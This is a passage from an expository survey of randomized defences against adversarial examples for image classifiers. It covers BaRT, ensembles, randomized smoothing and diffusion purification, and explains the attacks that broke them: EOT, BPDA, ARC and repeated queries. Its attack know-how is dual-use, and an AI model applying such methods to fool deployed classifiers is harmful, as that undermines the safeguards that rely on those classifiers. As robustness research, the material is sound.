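Pretending that the transformation changed nothing works reasonably well whenever $g(x)$ resembles $x$, and a defence has to keep the image recognizable for the network to classify it. Where this is too crude, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that imitates the transformation. Athalye and colleagues used EOT alone on cropping, BPDA alone on bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both together on total-variation minimization and quilting. The strongest of these defences had kept accuracy above 60%, but the attacks reduced it to 0% at the smallest perturbation that Guo and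 colleagues had considered.

A defence that works only if the attacker doesn't know the transformation relies on the secrecy of its design for protection rather than on randomness, and Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on such secrecy. This weakens the possible objection that Guo and colleagues had assumed an attacker without that knowledge, although Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger against someone without complete information about the process.

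Two other studies support the same conclusion. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene or photograph. Transforming the input made these networks much more robust to attacks that did not account for the transformation, but only marginally more robust to attacks that did. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, found that BPDA and EOT defeated all three randomized defences they tested, although more randomness forced the attacks to use more steps or larger changes. Sharad and colleagues suggest this might be enough where an attacker has to produce adversarial inputs in real time.

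### A barrage of transformations

If averaging works because the random transformations have a stable average, a defender might vary them so much that no single adversarial change survives them all. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) built a defence called BaRT on this idea in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. For each image, BaRT picks several transformations from a pool of 25, which includes added noise, reduced colour precision and changes to the image's frequencies. It applies them, up to ten per image in the tests, in random order with random settings.

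According to NVIDIA's article on the project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team could defeat any single transformation every time. With ten applied at once, a network's accuracy on ImageNet under attack was 36%, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. This is the 24-fold improvement claimed in the paper. Targeted attacks never succeeded. However, the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76% to 65%.

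Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with both EOT and BPDA, using up to 40 draws per step. The attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers, and the article compares this to cryptography, where a defence need only make an attack take too much computation to try. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because BaRT does not salt its copies to make each one different, so an attacker who finds an input that works on most draws has to do that computation only once.

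Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the attacks had been too weak. They rebuilt BaRT themselves, because its creators could not release the code, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The original evaluation had trained small networks to imitate the transformations and taken gradients from these. Sitawarin and colleagues compared that with other ways of getting a gradient, using EOT in every case:

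| Where the gradient comes from | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Networks trained to imitate the transformations | 52.3% |
| Treating every transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

Accuracy without an attack was 88.1%. The trained imitations did worse than the crudest approximation, probably in part because each pixel of an imitation's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping an image 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further. The imitations had also learned from untransformed images, but in the middle of a chain they received images that other transformations had already changed, and one inaccurate imitation could spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

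Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They used 33 transformations, all differentiable so that missing gradients could not distort the results, and ran an automated search for the most robust settings. The standard EOT attack reduced the defence's accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

The difference comes from noise in the gradients. Even after averaging, the attacker follows an estimate with some spread $\sigma$, and for smooth, convex problems the error left after $T$ steps is of the order of

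$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Neural networks aren't convex, so this is only a guide. When the second term dominates, three times as much noise requires nine times as many steps. If an attack stops before then, many images are still correctly classified, and the evaluator reports them as robust even though the search hasn't finished. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

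The new attack reduced the effect of the noise in three ways. First, it averaged the network's scores over the draws and then measured how far the best wrong label was ahead of the right one, whereas the standard attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Second, it gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that pass through the network's shortcut connections, which tend to agree better between draws. Third, it used momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction and so also averages over time. All three changes mattered. With the new loss and the reweighting but no momentum, accuracy fell only to 51%, and with the new momentum method but the old loss, it fell to 23%.

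AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, did even worse than plain EOT, leaving accuracy at 85.5%. It was designed for models that always give the same answer for the same input, and each of its attacks usually stops at the first misclassification. A randomized model may misclassify an input on one random draw but classify it correctly on most others, so the attack may stop before it finds a change that works reliably.

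On CIFAR-10 the tuned defence held up better, with 29.9% accuracy under the new attack compared with 0% for a normal network. Two deterministic networks trained on adversarial inputs reached 45.3% and 46.9%. Training the randomized defence on adversarial inputs raised its accuracy to 41.3%. On Imagenette the same training resulted in only 8.7% accuracy, probably because it used 50-step attacks, which are too weak against so much randomness.

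### Standard attacks with the same budget

By 2022 most researchers assumed that an attacker needed EOT to break a randomized defence. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by repeating earlier attacks without the averaging. The repeated attacks used one draw per step, smaller steps in most cases, and no more gradient computations than the originals. The table shows the three defences from 2017 and 2018 discussed above.

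| Defence | Gradient computations with EOT | Success rate | Gradient computations without EOT | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

They repeated the exercise with attacks on two later defences. The first attack succeeded in 98.4% of cases with 40,000 gradient computations instead of 100,000, and the second in 96.1% with an unchanged 4,000. In the second row of the table, two hundred ordinary gradient steps, each using a single random pattern, were enough to break the defence, even though Xie and colleagues had thought an attack on all their patterns computationally impossible.

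The worked example shows why. Thirty draws can be used for one step with a 97% chance of going the right way, or for thirty small steps with a 63% chance each. If the true gradient stays the same throughout the small steps, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones about 90% of the time, leaving the pixel on the right side of its starting point. PGD is then averaging over the draws across its steps, which Gao and colleagues call an implicit expectation across iterations.

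Explicit averaging starts to help when the randomness is large. Gao and colleagues tested it on randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. With a noise level of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded in 40.3% of targeted attacks, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. EOT is still the right way to evaluate a heavily randomized defence, but most of the published defences did not have enough randomness for averaging to be necessary.

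### Robustness against invariance

More randomness would therefore seem to be the answer, but it makes ordinary inputs harder to classify too. Developers usually deal with this by training the network on transformed images until it recognizes them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. A classifier $F$ is invariant to a set of transformations if

$$F(t(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every transformation } t \text{ and every input } x.$$

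If a network is exactly invariant to the transformation, the transformation never changes its answer. It therefore neither corrects errors on adversarial inputs nor causes errors on ordinary ones, and an attacker can ignore it. Real networks are only partly invariant, so the practical question is what happens to the defence as invariance increases.

Gao and colleagues work this out for a simple case with one-number inputs. The inputs of one class are normally distributed around $+1$ and those of the other around $-1$, both with variance 1. The best classifier takes the sign of $x$. An attacker may shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$. The defence adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, which both shifts and blurs the input. There are four stages: no defence, the defence with the old classifier, the defence with a classifier retrained to subtract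 the shift, and finally a majority vote over many draws. Putting $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ into their formulas gives:

| Stage | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, old classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
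| Retrained classifier with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column is the measure that Gao and colleagues use. By that measure, the defence helps at first, but retraining removes part of the gain. The majority vote removes the rest because it cancels the noise, leaving exactly the classifier that the developer started with. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robustness strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant.

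The last column is robust accuracy in the usual sense. By this measure, the defended classifier is never better than the undefended one, and it is worse for two of the four stages. The third column rises in the second row because the random shift makes the classifier fail on many inputs before any attack, which removes them from the count. Most of the remaining inputs belong to the class that the shift has moved well away from the boundary. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to errors that the randomness introduces.

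Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images and attacked the network before and after training it on transformed images. Training brought accuracy on unattacked images back above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With randomized smoothing at noise levels of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks were almost impossible at first, but they became much more effective once the network was trained to handle the noise.

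This makes the tension between premises 3 and 4 precise. The proof covers only the simple case, so it doesn't rule out a defence whose random draws agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that split into independent parts, such as recognizing a spoken word from different frequency bands. In their shorter account, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers. Random preprocessing can still hinder an attacker who has only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations.

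### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a more elaborate defence that seemed to be an exception to the pattern. It combines random input changes with voting inside a single network. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each before and after enlarging it to the original size, and gives the network the whole stack. It also varies the contrast, colour and position at random. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the possible labels.

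A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts the highest score any layer gave each label from all of that label's scores. It then takes the third-highest resulting score for each label, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the answer on their own. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without training on adversarial inputs.

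Some unusual evidence also supported the result. When an attack altered a blank image to make the network classify it as a cat, the image took on catlike features. Earlier researchers had seen this in networks that were truly robust, and it suggested that the gradients were useful to an attacker.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and found that the loss around an image was full of spikes. Fixing the random draw made the loss much smoother, and averaging over draws partly smoothed it. They also altered the model so that every image had an adversarial input nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time, which showed that it was too weak.

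They then strengthened the attack in stages. From the third row on, each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Inputs built on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
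| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so they could be off by several points, but the fall is far larger. The final 11.3% on CIFAR-10 is well below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached years earlier by training on adversarial inputs. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search, which suggests that the voting rule was hiding more of the gradient than the random draws were. But each stage's apparent contribution depends on the order of the stages, and the last stage also increased the number of draws, up to 100 per step.

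The attack used only existing techniques, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that breaking a new defence now mostly requires applying known methods carefully. They did not test the strongest versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan described, which used larger models, longer training and adversarial inputs, because those models were not public. The catlike images did appear, but they turned out to be poor evidence of robustness.

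The attackers also made a serious mistake in the first version of the re-evaluation. Each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original photograph, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above are corrected. For the new version, the team saved the finished images to disk and had a separate program check them against the original photographs and the unmodified defence.

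## Whether randomness itself makes a model harder to fool

The randomized defences in the previous section mostly failed because attackers found inputs that worked on nearly every draw. If no such input exists, an attacker who has to choose an input before the draw can't succeed on every draw, so in principle randomizing should help the defender. Game theory supports this argument, but the practical gain depends on whether real models have different weak points and how many tries the attacker gets.

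### A coin toss between two classifiers

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an attacker wants the system to mislabel a particular photograph. One small change, $a$, makes only $f_1$ err, another, $b$, makes only $f_2$ err, and no allowed change fools both. The attacker's chance of success is then:

| Defender's choice | Attacker uses $a$ | Attacker uses $b$ |
|---|---|---|
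| Always $f_1$ | 100% | 0% |
| Always $f_2$ | 0% | 100% |
| Fair coin toss | 50% | 50% |

If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker picks the change that beats it and succeeds every time. If the defender chooses between the two classifiers by tossing a fair coin after the attacker has committed to a change, each change succeeds half the time. A biased coin is worse for the defender, because if it selects $f_1$ 70% of the time, the attacker can use $a$, which beats $f_1$, and succeed 70% of the time.

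If a third change fooled both classifiers, the coin toss would achieve nothing. The argument therefore depends on premise 3 (nobody can, with similar effort, find an input that works on most variants), just as a salted model does. It also depends on the attacker choosing an input before the coin toss, since anyone who can predict the result succeeds every time.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning to classifiers in general. In its game, the attacker may alter any input up to a limit but incurs a small penalty for doing so. Under one version of the penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs that can cross the decision boundary, and only just across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where they land, but that creates a new boundary and a new best attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no stable outcome if neither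 side randomizes. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier there is a mixture of two classifiers that does better, even against the strongest attack on the mixture. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and otherwise uses the best reply to the attack on that classifier.

The proof covers only attackers who don't randomize, but this doesn't limit the result, because against a fixed mixture, choosing at random among several attacks can't do better than always using the best of them.

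The theorem guarantees an improvement but not its size. In Pinot and colleagues' illustration, an attacker can push eight points across an ordinary classifier's boundary. Training on adversarial inputs moves the boundary, which stops five of these attacks but exposes four other points, leaving seven vulnerable. If the model instead answers randomly in the strip where the two classifiers disagree, attacks succeed half the time on six of the original points and three newly exposed ones, and always on the other two original points, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

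### Early results from random choice

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called boosted adversarial training. They train one network to resist adversarial inputs, build a new set of inputs that fool it, and train a second network on those in the ordinary way. For each query, the system uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under an attack on the average loss was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 83% to 80%.

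Three years earlier, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, had also treated random choice among networks as a game. They presented it as a moving-target defence, although the set of networks is fixed and only the choice varies from query to query. The defender first decides how often to use each network. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching the system and then picks the best attack. The table gives the share of handwritten digits that each attack made each network misread. The last two rows follow from the first three.

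| Network that answers | Attack built on the convolutional network | Attack built on the perceptron | Attack built on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent network | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Each a third of the time | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5% of the time | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

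The last row shows the mixture that Sengupta and colleagues calculated. All three attacks work equally well against it, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. The defence is modest, since each attack still succeeds 70.8% of the time. On ImageNet, the best mixture of six networks classified 42% of altered images correctly, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

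Choosing uniformly can even do harm. After Sengupta and colleagues trained the three digit networks on adversarial inputs, the strongest attack fooled the best network on 20% of images, but it would have fooled a uniform mixture on about 23%, because the mixture also used a network that it fooled on 40%. (They tested that attack on only 20 images.)

Each attack in these experiments targeted a single network, so the attacker could only choose from a fixed set of attacks. The results show how well inputs transfer between networks, the subject of premise 2, but not what an attacker could achieve by searching for one input to use against the whole mixture.

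In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used many more variants. Their largest version has two blocks of 30 interchangeable channels and randomly picks one channel from each block for every query, which gives 900 possible networks. They had found that networks trained from different random starting weights had different vulnerable spots, and reasoned that an attack on the randomized network must find a weakness common to all the variants. The defence stopped 69.7% of PGD attacks, while the same network without switching stopped 29.2%.

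An attacker needs to fool all 900 networks only if every attempt must succeed, so Wang and colleagues' reasoning overstates the attacker's task. An input that fools 540 of them works 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report resistance to attacks that account for the randomness, and found that defences with more variable gradients stopped more attacks. The second finding is ambiguous because noisy gradients also make a defence look robust when the attack is unfinished, as happened with random image transformations.

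### An attack on a classifier that doesn't exist

Pinot and colleagues evaluated their defence carefully. With two networks and known probabilities, they could compute the average loss exactly instead of estimating it from random draws. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the average loss was the wrong thing to maximize.

Dbouk and Shanbhag began with linear classifiers, for which the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the classifiers' weight vectors. PGD would take exactly the same steps against a single classifier whose weights were that sum. They call this an auxiliary classifier, and it may not match any of the classifiers in the defender's mixture.

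For example, suppose a photograph lies 0.8 units from the boundary of $f_1$ and 0.8 units from the boundary of $f_2$, and the two boundaries are at right angles. The attacker may move it by 1 unit in any direction, and the defender tosses a fair coin. With the usual logistic loss:

| Attacker's move | Progress towards $f_1$'s boundary | Progress towards $f_2$'s boundary | Average loss | Chance of success |
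|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at $f_1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Diagonally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0% |

An attack that maximizes the average loss moves along the diagonal, which falls short of both boundaries. An evaluator would conclude that the mixture is completely robust for this photograph, although a simpler attack succeeds half the time. Running the search for longer doesn't help, because the diagonal has the higher loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same thing with real networks. When they gave the attack ten random restarts, the mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

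Averaging over the random draws worked against resizing and padding because all the draws fed the same network and shared most of their weak points. A change to the input that fooled the network on one draw usually fooled it on the others. Averaging is less reliable against a few models whose weak points lie in different directions.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, deals with the models one at a time:

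1. Take the models in order, starting with the one the defender uses most often.
2. Approximate the current model by a linear one near the current image, and find the shortest direction to its decision boundary.
3. Add enough of that direction to the existing change to fool this model, if the size limit allows, and rescale the result to fit the limit.
4. Keep the new change if the mixture's expected accuracy is no higher than before. Otherwise discard it.
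5. After the last model, start again from the new position.

For linear classifiers with two classes, a single pass of the attack provably finds a harmful change whenever one exists, provided every model classifies the original input correctly. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee. The table shows robust accuracy for pairs of networks produced by boosted adversarial training, and for the first network of each pair used alone.

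| Data and network | First network alone | Pair, attack on the average loss | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, a gain of about 11 to 15 points turns into a loss of 3 to 5. The loss comes from the second network, which had no protection of its own, so the attacker could fool it on practically any image. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, the mixture used this network about a tenth of the time. The first ResNet-20 withstands the attack on 45.66% of images, but the attacker can still fool the second network on those images and succeed a tenth of the time. If the attacker fools both networks on all the other images, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, close to the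 40.71% measured under ARC. The best policy under ARC was always to use the first network, without any randomness.

ARC did even more damage to three networks trained to differ from one another. Each network resisted about 87% of the inputs that fooled another, but choosing among them uniformly at random gave a robust accuracy of only 14.88% under ARC, compared with 43.36% under the older attack. Premise 2 therefore held quite well here, but premise 3 failed.

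### When a mixture does help

The attack did not refute the coin-toss argument, which is valid for models that meet its conditions. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out those conditions exactly for two classifiers. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier err. Let $s$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both, as in the coin-toss example. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if

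$$s > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

When this holds, a fair coin is the best mixture, and the attacker succeeds with probability

$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - s}{2}.$$

The formula comes from counting the attacker's wins. With a fair coin, the attacker always wins on images where one change fools both classifiers, and wins half the time on images where only one classifier is vulnerable. Half of $\eta_1 + \eta_2$ gives the right total for these two groups. But it counts each image in $s$ as a certain win, when the attacker has only an even chance, so the formula subtracts $s/2$.

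If each classifier can be fooled on 50% of images and $s$ is 10%, mixing reduces the attacker's success to 45%. For boosted adversarial training on the ResNet-20, $\eta_1$ is about 54% and $\eta_2$ is close to 100%, so $s$ would have to exceed 46% for mixing to beat the first network alone. But $s$ can't exceed 54%, because the first network can be fooled on only that share of images. For nearly all of them, there would have to be no single change that fools both networks, which is very unlikely because changes that fool one network often fool the other.

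These results imply that a developer should make all the models about equally robust and then reduce the overlap between their weak points. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, is designed to do this. Each new network starts as a copy of the last one and is trained on inputs that attack the whole mixture, including the new network. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way had a robust accuracy of 47.35% under ARC, compared with 41.99% for one network. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose, from 73.18% to 76.28%.

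Choosing at random among several networks does make a model harder to fool, but only slightly. If five networks each had 42% robust accuracy and no adversarial input fooled more than one of them, choosing among them at random could reach 88%. Most of the actual gain came without any effort to make the networks different, since five networks trained on adversarial inputs from different random starts reached 45.77%.

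Randomness was also unnecessary for the extra robustness, which comes from having several networks. Averaging the scores of four networks, with no random choice, gave 46.34%, compared with 46.44% for picking one of four BARRE networks at random for each query. The random version needs only a quarter of the computation, because it runs one network instead of four, and that is a good reason to use it on a small device.

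### Repeated tries

All these figures are for an attacker who gets one try per input. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. They call this weakness the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't have to improve the input between tries and only needs to see the label returned.

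If a randomized classifier is right with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it is right on all $N$ draws with probability $p^N$, which is about 36% for $p = 0.95$ and $N = 20$.

Repetition doesn't hurt a fixed classifier with the same average accuracy. Out of 100 adversarial inputs, it might get the same five wrong on every pass. The randomized classifier also gets about five wrong on each pass, but they vary from pass to pass, so after 20 passes it has answered correctly every time for only about 36 of the inputs. Since $p^N$ is never greater than $p$, repetition never helps a randomized classifier, and it does harm wherever the classifier is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same input.

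Repeated tries undo much of the benefit of mixing. In the coin-toss example, the attacker succeeds half the time with one try and 97% of the time within five. Even in the defender's ideal case, where the attacker can fool only one of five equally likely networks, the attacker succeeds within ten tries 89% of the time. Random choice therefore works best where the attacker gets only one try, as with the altered road sign.

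### What randomized smoothing guarantees

One randomized method comes with a proof. Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Suppose the underlying classifier gives the right label to a noisy copy with probability $p$, where $p$ is more than a half and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no change shorter than

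$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof works because changing the image only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, and a small shift leaves the old and new distributions mostly overlapping. Whatever the shape of the decision boundary, a change of length $d$ can't reduce the probability of a right answer from $p$ to below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the right answer is guaranteed to remain the most likely one for any change shorter than about 0.64. The usual per-pixel limit for CIFAR-10 allows a change of 0.031 to every value in the image, which has a length of about 1.7, so this guarantee doesn't cover every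 change within that limit.

The guarantee doesn't depend on hiding the draw, because $p$ is an average over all possible draws. It holds against an attacker who knows the weights and the noise level, and who sees the noise after each answer. Unpredictability matters only when estimating $p$ from a limited number of copies. An attacker who knew all 100 noise patterns in advance could build an input to beat those patterns, and the vote would no longer be a fair sample. Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate is therefore invalid if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it.

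Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of an input also reduces the damage from repeated tries, but it helps less near the decision boundary. With two classes, a label that the model gives to 70% of noisy copies on average fails to get a majority in a vote of 100 about once in 45,000 tries. At 55%, it fails about 18% of the time, so an attacker who repeats such an input will soon succeed. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the answers into votes. At every vote size they tried, up to the 100 copies used in the original method, repeated tries made the randomized version less robust than one that used the same noise every time.

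### Keeping the benefit without the randomness

If randomness only gives attackers repeated tries, a developer might prefer to draw the random values once and reuse them. Lucas and colleagues did this with three defences and attacked the fixed and random versions of each. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the input. The second defence adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more like the training data, and its two versions were almost equally robust.

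The third was DiffPure, the best-known form of diffusion purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. Diffusion purification uses one to clean each image before classification:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise, typically up to a tenth of the way to pure noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the noise and remove part of it.
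3. In the usual version, add a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about 100 times, until the noise is gone.
5. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

DiffPure is meant to drown out the attacker's changes with added noise, then use a diffusion model to restore the picture without them. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67% with the starting noise fixed, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with either three alternating patterns or full randomness. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from removing the noise, not from the randomness.

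They also argue that fixed defences are easier to test. With a fixed model, an evaluator can take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of possible changes and try every point on a grid. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a network whose defence was known to obscure its gradients, PGD found 86% of such images and the grid found 95%, a gap that exposed the obscured gradients.

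### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

DiffPure's 88% came from part of AutoAttack, which is a poor test of randomized models. Stronger attacks need the gradient through the whole cleaning process, averaged over many draws, and that takes a lot of computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, and *ADBM* (2024) both ran such attacks on DiffPure:

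| Evaluation | Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | PGD variant from AutoAttack | 88% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, one draw per step | 69.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 10 draws per step | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 48.9% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with full gradients, many steps and draws | 45.8% |

Some robustness remains, since the classifier alone scored 0% in Liu and colleagues' tests. But these figures are about the same as the 46% that Mądry and colleagues got by training on adversarial inputs, a method that needs only one run of one network per answer.

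Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker some or all of the exact noise the system would use. A version that added fresh noise at every cleaning step kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. A version without noise in the cleaning steps lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the starting noise. They concluded that diffusion purification works mostly by evading the most effective attack direction, and is not very good at removing adversarial changes.

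Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern. Their purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws, but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise throughout. The last figure conflicts with the 67% that Lucas and colleagues found for a single seed. The most likely explanation is that Lucas and colleagues fixed only the starting noise, which they describe as DiffPure's only random component, and left the noise in the cleaning steps random. Their weaker attack probably also raised their figure.

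Liu and Wei's measurements also contradict the idea that purification restores the original picture. Attacked images were on average 1.08 units from the originals before purification and 3.64 units away afterwards. Most of that movement depended on the noise, which affected the output about 170 times as much as the attacker's changes did. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of similar images to about a quarter of its radius, which makes it harder for a small change to reach the decision boundary. This shrinkage accounts for the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise.

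*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purification seldom reverses an adversarial change and more often weakens it by smoothing. It also explains that the simplest form of BPDA works badly here because it assumes the defence leaves an image nearly unchanged. That is true of blurring and JPEG compression, but a diffusion model alters even clean images considerably. Liu and Wei used BPDA on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% with the noise fixed, so both figures may be too high.

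Liu and Wei call the 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to poor gradients. That description is fair if the attacker can predict the noise, but a real attacker usually has to commit to an input before the draw. Against that attacker, the extra robustness is illusory if some input fools the purifier on most draws and current attacks can't find it. If each draw really has its own weak points, the randomness helps as it does in the coin-toss example.

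The evidence so far fits two explanations, that each noise draw has its own weak points and that the attacks stopped too early. Attacks built for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw only to 0.17. We would expect such low correlations under the first explanation. But Liu and colleagues' longer attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by another seven points, so at least the shorter attack had stopped too early.

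An attacker can try a randomized model more than once. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps and counted an image as lost if it was misclassified even once in 100 attack iterations. By that measure, the purifier's accuracy was 14.1%, though some of the errors came from variation in its output rather than from the attack.

The computing time needed to attack these systems is also a weak protection. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to run their longest attack on 1,024 ImageNet-sized images. That is a long time for a researcher who wants a reliable average, but it works out at about 1.3 hours on one card for each image. An attacker may need only one image and, as with BaRT, has to run the search only once.

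### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise is more useful against an attacker who has neither the weights nor a good surrogate model. Such an attacker has to find out which way to change an image by sending the model slightly different versions and comparing its answers, and noise can hide the differences between those answers.

Suppose a small change to an image raises the score of the wrong label by 0.001. If the model's answers don't vary, the attacker can detect this with two queries. If random noise makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attacker needs about 1,600 queries, half for each version of the image, to be about 98% sure which version scores higher. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of queries. The attacker can settle for less certainty and take more steps, as gradient attacks do, but will still need many more queries than without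 the noise. This makes it much harder to work around a limit on queries per account, or a rule that blocks users who send hundreds of nearly identical images.

Lucas and colleagues otherwise advise against randomness, but they accept that it helps against query-based attacks, citing a 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues as evidence. They add that this makes defences harder to evaluate, because evaluators use the same attacks to check whether a defence is merely hiding its gradients.

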